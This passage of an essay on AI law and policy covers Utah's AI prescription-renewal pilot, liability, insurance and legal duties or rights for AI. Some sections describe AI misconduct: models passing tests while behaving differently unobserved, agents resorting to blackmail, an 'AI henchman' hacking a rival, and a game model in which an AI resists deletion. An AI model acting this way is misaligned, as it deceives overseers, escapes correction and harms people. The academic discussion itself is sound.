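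The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets the terms, which last 12 months. The state's licensing division promises not to enforce the rules on unlicensed practice against the AI's prescription renewals. It also waives some rules on professional conduct for a doctor who serves only as the named prescriber. Other laws still apply, and anyone the system harms keeps every legal remedy. The office or the company can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

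A renewal goes through four steps:

1. The patient proves who they are and sends a photograph of the old label or pill bottle.
2. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a record of the medicines that pharmacies have dispensed.
3. It asks the patient about their condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses.
4. If the case fits clinical guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

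Doctronic's system can only renew medicines on a list of about 190. It may not renew controlled drugs, start a new treatment or change an existing one. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor to review a case. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain. It must also report to the state every month on approvals, refusals and cases where doctors disagreed with the AI.

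Human review decreases in three phases. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy, and from then on they check between 5% and 10% of renewals each month. Press accounts describe looser or stricter versions. Fortune (2026), for example, reported that the first phase covers 250 renewals in each category of medicine. Every version resembles what Collingridge recommended, because the state learns from a decision it can easily reverse.

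### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement only after the event, and called for an immediate suspension. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state refused. The law firm Hooper Lundy quotes the state's finding that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care". Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that none of the five specialists who oversaw the programme was a doctor. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

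Critics particularly disliked that the AI did not need to see a patient's full medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered requiring access to the record but rejected the idea, for reasons that closely follow the welfarist rule. Pharmacists in most states can already give emergency refills based on dispensing history alone, so a strict requirement would hold the AI to a standard that several human channels for refills do not meet. About 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and the requirement could exclude the people with the most to gain. The memorandum also includes the harm of doing nothing, citing an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

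The office admitted that its comparison was imperfect. Emergency doctors can examine their patients, and full records matter most for the long-term illnesses that Doctronic handles. The office recommended that the company encourage patients to share their records or accept a free remote appointment, and that it note why any patients refuse.

The same memorandum proposed tightening other rules by taking flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, off the list and requiring the AI to ask about signs of bleeding before it renewed certain blood thinners. It also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. A permissive regime depends on victims being able to sue, and these terms could have made suing pointless. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*,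 a set of slides for the licensing board, lists clearer liability terms and the removal of one drug among the changes to the pilot.

### What the results measure

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Where doctors and the AI disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor-to-moderate at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses that could be exploited through deliberate misuse, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

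Fierce Healthcare gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. Doctors considered 31% of the AI's escalations on clinical grounds "overly cautious".

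These figures are encouraging but limited. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent review. The doctors judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so they could miss a danger it had not asked about. The figures also measure agreement with doctors rather than improvements in patients' health. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, with a doctor authorising every renewal, so the results show how well the AI advises doctors but are little evidence of how safely it would prescribe alone.

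Utah has gone further without waiting for that evidence. In October 2026 it allowed Nolla Health's AI to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by doctors and prices from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The state's agreement with Nolla preserves legal remedies for people who are "physically harmed", narrower wording than in Doctronic's agreement (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

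### Putting a price on driving

A rough figure may be enough to weigh road safety against the pleasure of driving, although Eidenmüller doubts that a utilitarian can do this. If 40 million people drive in the country where human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, and the government values each prevented death at €5 million, replacing all drivers with machines that are 10% safer would save 100 lives a year. That is worth €500 million, or €12.50 per driver. If the average driver would pay more than that each year to keep driving, a ban would lower total welfare. The threshold rises to €112.50 for machines that are 90% safer, and to only €125 even for perfect ones.

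A full calculation would add injuries, travel time and the price of the cars. But it only has to show whether people's enjoyment of driving is worth more than the lives a ban would save, which doesn't require measuring that enjoyment exactly. The government could also let people choose by charging each driver for the extra risk, which would come to €12.50 a year when driverless cars are 10% safer. A welfarist could therefore protect human driving better than Eidenmüller fears. His other worry, that driverless traffic might spoil the pleasure of driving, is harder to value in money because people would have to predict how they will feel on roads that do not yet exist.

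Money is also a poor measure of pleasure when people have different incomes. A rich driver might pay €1,000 a year to keep driving and a poor one €50, even if both enjoy it equally. A welfarist can correct for this by giving more weight to the poor driver's euros, but has to decide how much more. Kaplow and Shavell have long argued that governments should redistribute income through taxes and benefits and leave other laws to maximise the total benefit, measured in money. This approach helps a lorry driver who loses her job to a machine only if the government actually pays her.

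In Utah the gains and the risks may fall largely on the same people, which makes the pilot easier to defend. A patient without a doctor may get her blood pressure tablets on time, and she is also the one who suffers if the AI overlooks a problem. But nobody has calculated whether the benefits outweigh the harms. The 125,000 deaths come from missed medication of every kind, and faster renewals don't help patients who forget their tablets. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, but he includes people who cannot afford the medicine. Utah would need to know how many patients took their medicine because of the AI, how many of them would otherwise have fallen ill, and how many the AI harmed.

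## Liability and insurance in place of prior permission

When Utah exempted Doctronic from its licensing rules, it kept patients' right to sue. Some economists and lawyers would make that right the main control on AI. Anyone could use an AI system without asking permission, but somebody would have to pay for the harm it did. A hospital that expects its diagnostic software to cost €200,000 a year in compensation has a reason to fix the software or drop it, even if no official has inspected it.

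### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; final version 1984), Shavell identified four factors that decide whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Companies often know more than regulators about the risks of their own products, which favours liability over prior permission. A company that has tested its chatbot for months knows better than a ministry which safeguards are worthwhile. A clinic that buys a diagnostic program has no such advantage, and a regulator who collects error reports from 500 clinics may notice a fault that no single clinic would see. With the newest AI models, even the developer may not foresee what the system will do.

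A company's ability to pay matters because it can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a start-up with €2 million sells software that has a 1% chance each year of causing €50 million of harm, and a €100,000 safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent an average of €250,000 of harm a year but save the company only €10,000, so the company won't buy it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Kovac (2021), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, argues that this problem could undermine liability for AI that behaves in ways its designers never intended, and concludes that governments need to set safety rules in advance.

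Injurers escape lawsuits when victims don't know who harmed them, or that anyone did. A cyclist hit by a driverless car knows they were harmed, but an applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software may never find out. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives a partial remedy, which works only if some victims sue. If injurers have to pay in only a fraction *q* of cases, courts should multiply the damages by 1/*q*. When one victim in four succeeds, for example, each successful victim should receive four times the harm.

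Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system uses up a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But these costs arise only after someone has been hurt, whereas a licensing office has to examine harmless products too. Shavell (2012) develops this point in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. If 10,000 firms use warehouse robots and one robot injures somebody, a court examines one firm, while inspectors would have to visit all 10,000.

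Together, these factors favour liability for self-driving cars from a rich manufacturer. They favour regulation for hiring software, whose victims rarely sue, and for any system that could kill thousands of people. Shavell drew a similar line between everyday accidents and serious hazards to health or the environment. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both generally works best, because regulators know too little about individual risks and injurers may be too poor to pay damages or too hard to sue. A moderate safety standard can restrain start-ups that couldn't pay damages, while liability pushes richer companies to do more than the standard requires.

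Regulation can even encourage people to use AI. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, start from the fact that courts make mistakes, so even a careful company may lose a lawsuit. A safety standard that protects compliant companies from some claims may give them the confidence to sell a useful product.

### How strict liability limits use

A court can make someone pay only for harm they cause through carelessness (negligence) or for all the harm they cause (strict liability). Suppose a delivery robot's trip is worth €5 to the firm that runs it. Precautions that cost €3 a trip would cut the expected harm to passers-by from €10 to €4. Even with the precautions, each trip leaves society €2 worse off, because it produces €5 but costs €7 (€3 in precautions and €4 in expected harm).

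Under negligence, a court would expect the firm to take the precautions, since they cost €3 and prevent €6 of harm. Once the firm has taken them, it owes nothing for the remaining accidents. It gains €2 a trip while passers-by lose €4, so it keeps running the robot. Under strict liability, the firm would bear both the €3 for precautions and the €4 of remaining harm, so it would cancel the trip.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) introduced this distinction between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) gives figures for a repeatable activity. The table applies them to delivery trips, with precautions that cost 3 and expected harm of 10 per trip.

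| Trip | Value to the firm | Firm's gain under negligence | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 37 | 27 |
| Second | 20 | 17 | 7 |
| Third | 9 | 6 | −4 |
| Fourth | 2 | −1 | −11 |

The firm makes three trips under negligence, although the third does more harm than good. It stops after two under strict liability, because its own gain then equals society's.

Courts could in theory call the third trip negligent, but they would need to know what it was worth. They can judge whether a vehicle braked too late more easily than whether its journey was necessary. Self-driving vehicles record every kilometre, so their journeys are easy to count, but the value of each journey is still hard to determine.

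Strict liability has the opposite weakness, because pedestrians who receive full compensation have no financial reason to avoid streets full of robots. A court can refuse to compensate someone who steps out without looking, but it can't easily rule that she should have stayed at home. Shavell showed that no liability rule gives both sides the right incentive, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. The choice of rule depends on whose activity most needs limiting, and few people would want pedestrians to go out less to allow more robot deliveries.

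### Where welfarists and their critics agree

In *Machine Performance and Human Failure*, Eidenmüller gives two welfarist reasons for strict liability for self-driving cars. Courts would struggle to define the right level of care for such a car, and only strict liability affects how much people use it. He thinks a Kantian would have no strong view but lean towards strict liability because it protects people's safety better. It might leave people fewer self-driving cars to choose from, but he considers that a small loss of freedom. He would extend the rule to medicine, so that the owner of a machine that takes over the crucial parts of diagnosis or treatment pays for its mistakes even if nobody was careless.

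This agreement covers only what happens after an accident. A Kantian who accepts strict liability can still refuse to let the car on the road until it is much safer than a human driver.

A welfarist should also compare the machine's harm with the harm from what it replaces. Suppose a careful human driver causes €10 of expected harm on a journey and a machine causes €4. If the driver is liable only for negligence but the machine's owner or maker is strictly liable, the driver pays nothing and the owner or maker pays €4. Some people will then drive themselves because it is cheaper, even though it is more dangerous. The economic study *Liability for Robots* argues that encouraging people to replace human activity with robots could, on its own, greatly reduce the cost of accidents. It proposes a blend of negligence and strict liability.

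Another solution is to apply strict liability to journeys by human drivers as well. German law already does this, as *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains. The vehicle's owner is strictly liable and must carry insurance, and the 2017 amendment kept this rule for automated cars. An owner whose car causes fewer accidents can then pay a lower premium, whether a person or the car is driving.

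### Makers or users

Gerhard Wagner, the Berlin law professor who wrote *Law by Algorithm* with Eidenmüller, wants manufacturers to pay for accidents because they can rewrite a car's software and its passengers can't. In *Robot Liability*, Wagner (2018) opposes making the machine itself liable, because users would then bear the cost of accidents instead of the companies that design the algorithms. When the European Commission proposed stricter product liability, Wagner (2023) supported it as the right response to digital technology and rejected shifting responsibility to users.

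Wagner also explains that asking whether a human would have avoided a particular accident is misleading, because a self-driving car may prevent most ordinary crashes and still miss a freak event that any person would have noticed. A court that compared the car with a human driver one accident at a time could find the car at fault even if it was safer overall. Strict liability avoids that comparison, since the manufacturer pays whether or not a human would have avoided the accident, and can decide whether preventing the rare failure is worth the cost.

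Manufacturer liability may do less to prevent accidents once self-driving cars mostly collide with each other. *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019) considers a crash between two cars that causes a loss of $25,000 to the traveller in each, so the accident costs society $50,000. If each manufacturer pays for the harm to the other car's traveller, it passes that $25,000 on to its own customer through a charge per mile. The other manufacturer covers the customer's own loss, so she treats an accident as costing $25,000, the same as if nobody were liable. As a result, she travels too much and pays too little for safety.

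Shavell proposes that manufacturers pay the damages to the state. Each traveller would then bear her own $25,000 loss as well as the $25,000 charge. This corrects the incentive but leaves injured people to rely on their own insurance, which would be hard to defend to a family that has lost its income. His model also assumes that every accident involves two vehicles. When a car hits a pedestrian, ordinary strict liability makes the manufacturer pay for the whole loss.

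Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* proposes a national fund, financed by manufacturers, to compensate injured people so that they would no longer have to sue. But the fund would reward safety only if manufacturers whose cars caused more accidents had to contribute more.

### Harm too large to pay for

No company could compensate the victims of an AI system that killed millions of people. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, argues that most of the expected harm from advanced AI lies in disasters of this size. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for this risk before such a disaster happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay punitive damages, meaning damages beyond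 what the victim lost.

Suppose an AI agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. It also has a 1-in-10 chance of a smaller failure of the same kind, such as breaking into another company's servers and doing $1 million of damage before someone stops it. The developer could pay for the break-in but not for the catastrophe. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages for the break-in, the developer would face an additional expected liability of $1 billion in advance, equal to the expected loss from the catastrophe. In general, the punitive award is the expected catastrophic loss divided by the probability of the smaller failure.

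The calculation depends on a probability that nobody can observe. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a million, the right award would be $100 million instead of $10 billion. Experts for the two sides could easily disagree by that much, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them. The method also doesn't work if a catastrophe could happen without a smaller accident first.

Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, they could train an agent to avoid small break-ins that people would notice, while leaving it just as capable of a large one. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger. He would set higher punitive damages for the kinds of harm whose prevention also does most to prevent catastrophe. This would improve the incentive, but courts would also have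 to estimate how much preventing each kind of harm reduces the risk of catastrophe.

American law is a further obstacle, because courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the ratio in the example is 10,000 to one.

Weil (2024) nevertheless wants liability to be central to AI governance. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators have proper rules. Shavell's factors favour their view for catastrophes, because the developer can't pay for the damage and the victims may not be alive to sue. Weil's strongest reply is that regulators may not know what to require either, but a developer who faces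 the expected cost has a reason to find out.

### Compulsory insurance

Governments could require AI companies to insure against the harm they might do. Weil's plan includes insurance requirements that grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk he gave there.

Insurance could change the judgment-proof start-up's decision. Leaving out the insurer's costs and profit, full cover for its 1% chance of causing €50 million of harm would cost €500,000 a year. The €100,000 safeguard would cut the premium by €250,000, so the start-up would now buy it. This works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard is in place. Otherwise, as Shavell points out, full cover weakens the incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for the accidents.

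Insurers also need records of past accidents to set a price, and new AI systems have few. They worry that one faulty model could fail in thousands of companies at once, so they could not spread the risk over unrelated accidents as they usually do. New standard policy wordings, in use in the United States since January 2026, let insurers exclude harm from generative AI. Compulsory insurance would work as a ban if nobody sold it, and much like licensing by private companies if only a few insurers did.

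Nuclear power offers a partial model. Operators of large American reactors must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund, but the law caps their total liability. A cap makes the risk insurable by leaving the largest losses to the public, but Weil wants AI developers to take those losses into account.

### The law in Europe and the United States

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers new products from 9 December 2026, also makes manufacturers of software and other goods liable for faults that arise later through updates or machine learning under their control. Victims need not prove carelessness, but they must show that the product was defective and caused their injury. This is less strict than the rule in Shavell's models, where causing the harm is enough.

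The directive makes it easier for victims to prove their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers can still generally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for AI that behaves in ways its makers did not expect, though member states may remove it.

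Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover discrimination, so a wrongly rejected job applicant has to rely on other laws. A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have given people suing over somebody's fault access to evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume, under certain conditions, that the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Fault-based claims therefore depend largely on national law.

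American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting, which must be uncommon as well as risky. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, wants them to treat the development of the most advanced AI in the same way. Using AI is common, but only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so courts could plausibly apply the rule to developers. Shavell (2018), in *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts*, would drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon, since a common activity can be just as dangerous. Only the United States has this requirement among the countries whose law Shavell (2024) examined.

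Victims have used existing law with some success. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used before he killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

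In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system. The jury assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and the rest to the driver. About $200 million of the award was punitive damages. That was nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation, but far below the ratios Weil's proposal could require.

Legislators have proposed going further. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products throughout the United States and let victims sue in federal court. A Rhode Island bill from the same year, closer to Weil's position, would have made developers liable for certain injuries to people who had not used the AI, even if the developers had taken every reasonable precaution.

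## Whether machines should carry legal duties or hold rights

The Rhode Island bill would have made a developer pay when its AI model did something that would count as negligent, or as a deliberate wrong, if an adult human had done it. All the legal duties would have fallen on people, but some lawyers now propose putting duties on AI systems themselves. Others would give AI systems rights, including the right to own property, because they think this would make people safer.

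### Duties without personality

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents should have legal duties. They consider agents that can do any computer task as well as a human expert. Suppose a company tells such an agent to win a contract, and the agent works out that the cheapest way is to break into a rival's email. What they call an "AI henchman" would do it unless it expected the break-in to cost the company more than it gained. A law-following AI would refuse, even if the company ordered the break-in.

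O'Keefe and colleagues propose a new legal category, the legal actor. The law attributes actions to a legal actor and imposes duties on it, but need not give it any rights. The law already separates rights from duties in the case of a newborn baby, who can own a house but owes nobody a duty of care. An AI agent is a candidate for duties, even without rights, because it can read a law and act differently as a result. Nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could tell that its owner was about to commit murder and could retract its own blade, O'Keefe and colleagues would think it reasonable to require it to do so.

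*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) rejects slavery, the worst precedent for duties without rights, and finds better ones in finance and property. Spanish law recognises "entities without legal personality", such as investment funds and communities of flat owners. Each has its own tax number and assets, and people can sue it. A Spanish investment fund also needs a regulator's permission before it can operate. English unit trusts work in a similar way. On this model, an AI agent would have money set aside to pay fines, and a regulator could cut off its computing power if it kept trying to break the law. However, these funds have human managers with careers and savings to lose, so the precedents show how a victim could claim against an AI agent but not how to make the agent obey.

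Many laws also depend on a person's state of mind. Theft, for example, requires intent, and critics object that a machine has no intentions. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention is largely a plan to bring something about, together with a tendency to avoid whatever would prevent it. An agent can have a plan whether or not it feels anything.

The proposal would prioritise the core of criminal law, constitutional law and the basic law on compensating people for wrongs, rather than require agents to obey every law perfectly. It might let an agent take some legal risks. Developers and users would also remain responsible for making sure that their agents follow the law.

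### Why government comes first

A human official who receives an illegal order may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison. An AI agent built only to serve its superiors would have neither reason to refuse. Lawsuits are also a weaker check on governments than on companies, because immunity rules protect many American officials and a president can pardon federal crimes. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require anyone who wants to use an AI agent in government to show first that the agent follows the law. This requirement amounts to a licence, so the proposal is a form of strict control.

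They are less sure about private companies, which victims can sue more easily. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal in Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants thought holding companies liable for their agents, much as employers are liable for their staff, could be enough. Others doubted this, partly because insurance against cyberattacks does not seem to have made companies more careful. Few disputed that liability would restrain a government's AI agents less than it does its human officials.

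A law-following AI agent protects citizens only as far as the law does. If a legislature passes a cruel but constitutional law, human officials may deliberately delay carrying it out, while a workforce of law-following agents would carry it out in full from the first day.

### Which reading of the law

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to good values as a way for developers to guide AI agents, because elected legislatures make law, anyone can look it up, and courts can settle disputes about what it means. But an agent can't wait for a court each time a law is unclear, so its developers have to decide how it should interpret the law.

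Suppose a city forbids landlords to raise a tenant's rent by more than 5% a year, and a landlord tells an AI agent to maximise her income. The agent might keep the rent where it is and add a compulsory fee for using the lift, which the wording of the law allows. An agent that followed the law's purpose would refuse, but it would first have to decide what the city was trying to achieve and how far to take that aim. Hernandez Delgado argues that this brings back the disagreements about values that law was supposed to avoid. That is partly true, though the agent has less to decide than it would without a law, and a court can correct it later.

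People also dislike perfect enforcement, even of laws they support, such as speed limits. An unconscious patient's records might help an emergency doctor abroad, for example, when a data protection rule requires a form that nobody signed. A nurse would probably send the records anyway, but an agent that obeyed every rule would not. O'Keefe and colleagues can answer that agents need to follow only the most important laws strictly, and many legal systems excuse someone who breaks a rule to prevent a greater harm. But then somebody has to choose which laws an agent may break. If the developer chooses, the proposal loses some of its democratic appeal.

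The legal philosopher William Lucy and others have asked whether technology that controls behaviour could displace law. Drivers can disobey a speed limit and defend themselves in court, but a device that limits the car's speed removes that choice. An AI agent that always obeys the law loses no freedom that matters if it has no interests of its own, and its user can still break the law herself. Lawmaking may suffer more. Legislatures repeal some bad laws because many people break them and juries refuse to convict. If agents that never disobeyed did most of the work, legislators would be less likely to notice such laws.

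### Compliance for show

Hernandez Delgado accepts that the law could impose duties on AI agents, but doubts that engineers can make the agents obey. An agent may learn to behave lawfully in tests, because that gets it released, and behave differently when nobody is checking. She calls this "performative compliance". In experiments from 2024, capable models recognised when developers were testing them and adjusted their behaviour to pass. In experiments from 2025, agents resorted to blackmail and other harmful acts that nobody had told them to commit, often despite explicit instructions not to.

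She proposes a test that compares how lawfully a model behaves in different contexts, training that makes lawful conduct part of the model's self-concept, and monitoring after release. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that agents will not follow the law by default and that current methods cannot guarantee that they will. The lack of a guarantee matters most in government, where they want proof of lawful behaviour in advance. A ministry that trusted a test might replace officials who would have refused an illegal order with an agent that only appeared likely to refuse it.

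### Would utilitarians make robots legal persons?

Eidenmüller expects some societies to go much further than imposing duties on machines. *The Rise of Robots and the Law of Humans* (2017) concludes that a society whose deep normative structure is utilitarian should, before long, treat smart robots like humans by giving them legal personality and letting them own property and make contracts.

Oxford Law Blogs' *Robots' Legal Personality* gives three reasons for granting robots legal personality. First, smart robots act much as humans would in similar situations. Second, people treat human-like robots as if they were human, so protecting robots could send a signal against mistreating people. Third, the law already grants personality to corporations, which are no more real than robots.

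A utilitarian society would grant robots legal personality only if this made people, or robots, better off. Whether robots resemble people or corporations would matter only if it affected somebody's well-being, which might include the robots' own if they can suffer. The society would also consider the harms of granting personality. For example, a company might leave its victims to sue a robot that owned almost nothing.

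### Hanson's retirement abroad

In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that people would be better off if robots shared their laws, and that people should tolerate quite different values in capable robots that obey the law. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Overcoming Bias : Prefer Law To Values*, he compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they mostly need their neighbours to respect their property. If the robots used the same law among themselves as with people, human savings could buy a comfortable life in a much richer world. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson pointed out that people have long used trade, contracts and treaties to live in peace with strangers.

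A reply to Hanson, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, argues that people would gain far more from an AI that wanted them to be happy than from trading with one that didn't. This is a good reason to try to build the first kind of AI, but Hanson's argument matters most if that attempt fails.

His argument is weaker on whether robots would keep sharing their law with people. Robots that seized human property might undermine the rules that protect their own property. But they could also pass a law that protected only robots' property, as human societies have often denied property rights to foreigners or slaves while protecting everyone else's.

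### A game between humans and AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model a similar idea mathematically. They consider AI that outperforms people at most paid work, carries out long-term plans and has goals somewhat different from its owner's. The owner has good reason to delete such an AI and install a more useful one. The AI then has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to shut it down.

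In the model, each side can either ignore the other or attack it, which means trying to disable it permanently. The table shows how much each side gets, in arbitrary units.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If the other side is peaceful, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000. If the other side attacks, fighting back brings 1,000 instead of nothing. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they left each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

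Legal duties don't deter an AI that already expects people to destroy it, because it has nothing more to lose by breaking the law. A right not to be deleted may help a little. People could still make the AI work for them nearly all the time, and Salib and Goldstein suppose payoffs in that case of 1,500 for the AI if it obeys and 3,500 for people. The AI would obey because fighting would bring it only 1,000, and people would prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they get by ignoring the AI.

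This peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have only 3,999 to share with the AI, which is too little to give the AI at least 1,000 and keep at least 3,000 for themselves. People might also repeal the right once it became burdensome, and the AI could foresee this.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong it, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power, which would benefit both sides. A court could enforce that trade, but a contract never to attack would be useless because there might be no court left to enforce it after an attack. In their model, each side gains 3 units of benefit from each trade. After 1,667 trades, each has 5,001, which is more than it could get by attacking.

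### What the model leaves out

This result assumes that both sides value a distant trade as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic in suggesting that, without this assumption, peace would generally just require more trades. Suppose a side values each trade 0.1% less than the one before, because it is impatient or thinks the arrangement may collapse. Even an endless series of trades is then worth only 3,000 to it, so it would do better to attack. If each trade brought 6 instead of 3, the series would be worth 6,000 and peace would again be the better choice. Whether trade prevents conflict therefore depends on how its value compares with what an attacker could seize, and nobody knows that.

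Each side must also trust the other, because a side that stays peaceful gets nothing if the other attacks. If peace is worth 6,000 to each side, staying peaceful is the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to do the same. If peace is worth 14,000, a chance of just over 10% that the other side will stay peaceful is enough. Salib and Goldstein accept that both sides might still attack out of distrust, but they think a law granting the AI rights would reduce this danger by showing it that people want to cooperate.

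They also cite evidence that trade prevents violence among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less religious conflict. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But trade doesn't always prevent war, as Britain and Germany showed in 1914, and this evidence comes from humans, who, unlike AIs, can't copy themselves or work day and night.

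An AI that was better than people at everything could still gain from trading with them. If it can earn €1 million an hour by designing drugs, it should pay a technician to maintain its computers, even if it could do the job twice as fast. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this argument fails if people need energy that the AI could put to better use, or if the AI has so much computing power that doing one task never takes capacity from another. They also write that if an AI could easily defeat humanity and had no use for it, people would die whether or not the AI had rights.

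Rights could also make AI more dangerous, since an AI that owns property can buy weapons or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach conditions. For example, courts might enforce an AI's contracts only while it did not use its wealth to become more able to harm people. Such a duty could work because an AI with rights would have something to lose.

The two proposals are compatible, and O'Keefe and colleagues take no position on whether AI should have legal personality. The main disagreement is over why an AI would obey. O'Keefe and colleagues want engineers to build in the motive, while Salib and Goldstein plan for the possibility that engineers fail. People don't need to grant an AI rights to get its cooperation if the engineers succeed, but if they fail, legal duties won't restrain an AI strong enough to resist.

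Hernandez Delgado describes a compromise that Weil has suggested, in which trusted people would make contracts on an AI's behalf and promise to pass the benefits on to it. This would reward the AI for good behaviour without making it a legal person. But the AI couldn't enforce the promise, so it would have to trust those people to keep it.

### Can machines understand rules?

On Oxford Law Blogs, Eidenmüller opposes legal personality for robots, partly because he thinks only humans understand what rights and obligations mean. He says engineers can program a robot to conform to a rule, but the robot cannot follow the rule because it manipulates symbols without grasping their meaning. He adds that robots will never be able to interpret texts.

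Machines can now work out what a legal rule requires. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while the company's o3 model earned several A+ grades in 2025. When judging whether someone was careless, language models, like jurors, give more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness. The best models of late 2026 are more capable still, and can apply an unfamiliar rule to new facts, explain their answer and point out where the rule's wording defeats its purpose. Even a model that only pretends to obey a rule during a test has to know what the rule requires.

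Eidenmüller could reply that real understanding needs conscious experience, which exam results can't show. But the law doesn't require understanding of everyone it treats as a person. Babies and people in comas have legal personality, and so do corporations, which have no minds of their own. Eidenmüller answers that corporations act through humans, who take the final decisions "at least for the time being". That answer weakens as companies leave more decisions to AI.

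The argument from understanding therefore gives little reason to deny machines legal personality. It also doesn't justify trusting them, since a model can fully understand a law and still break it.

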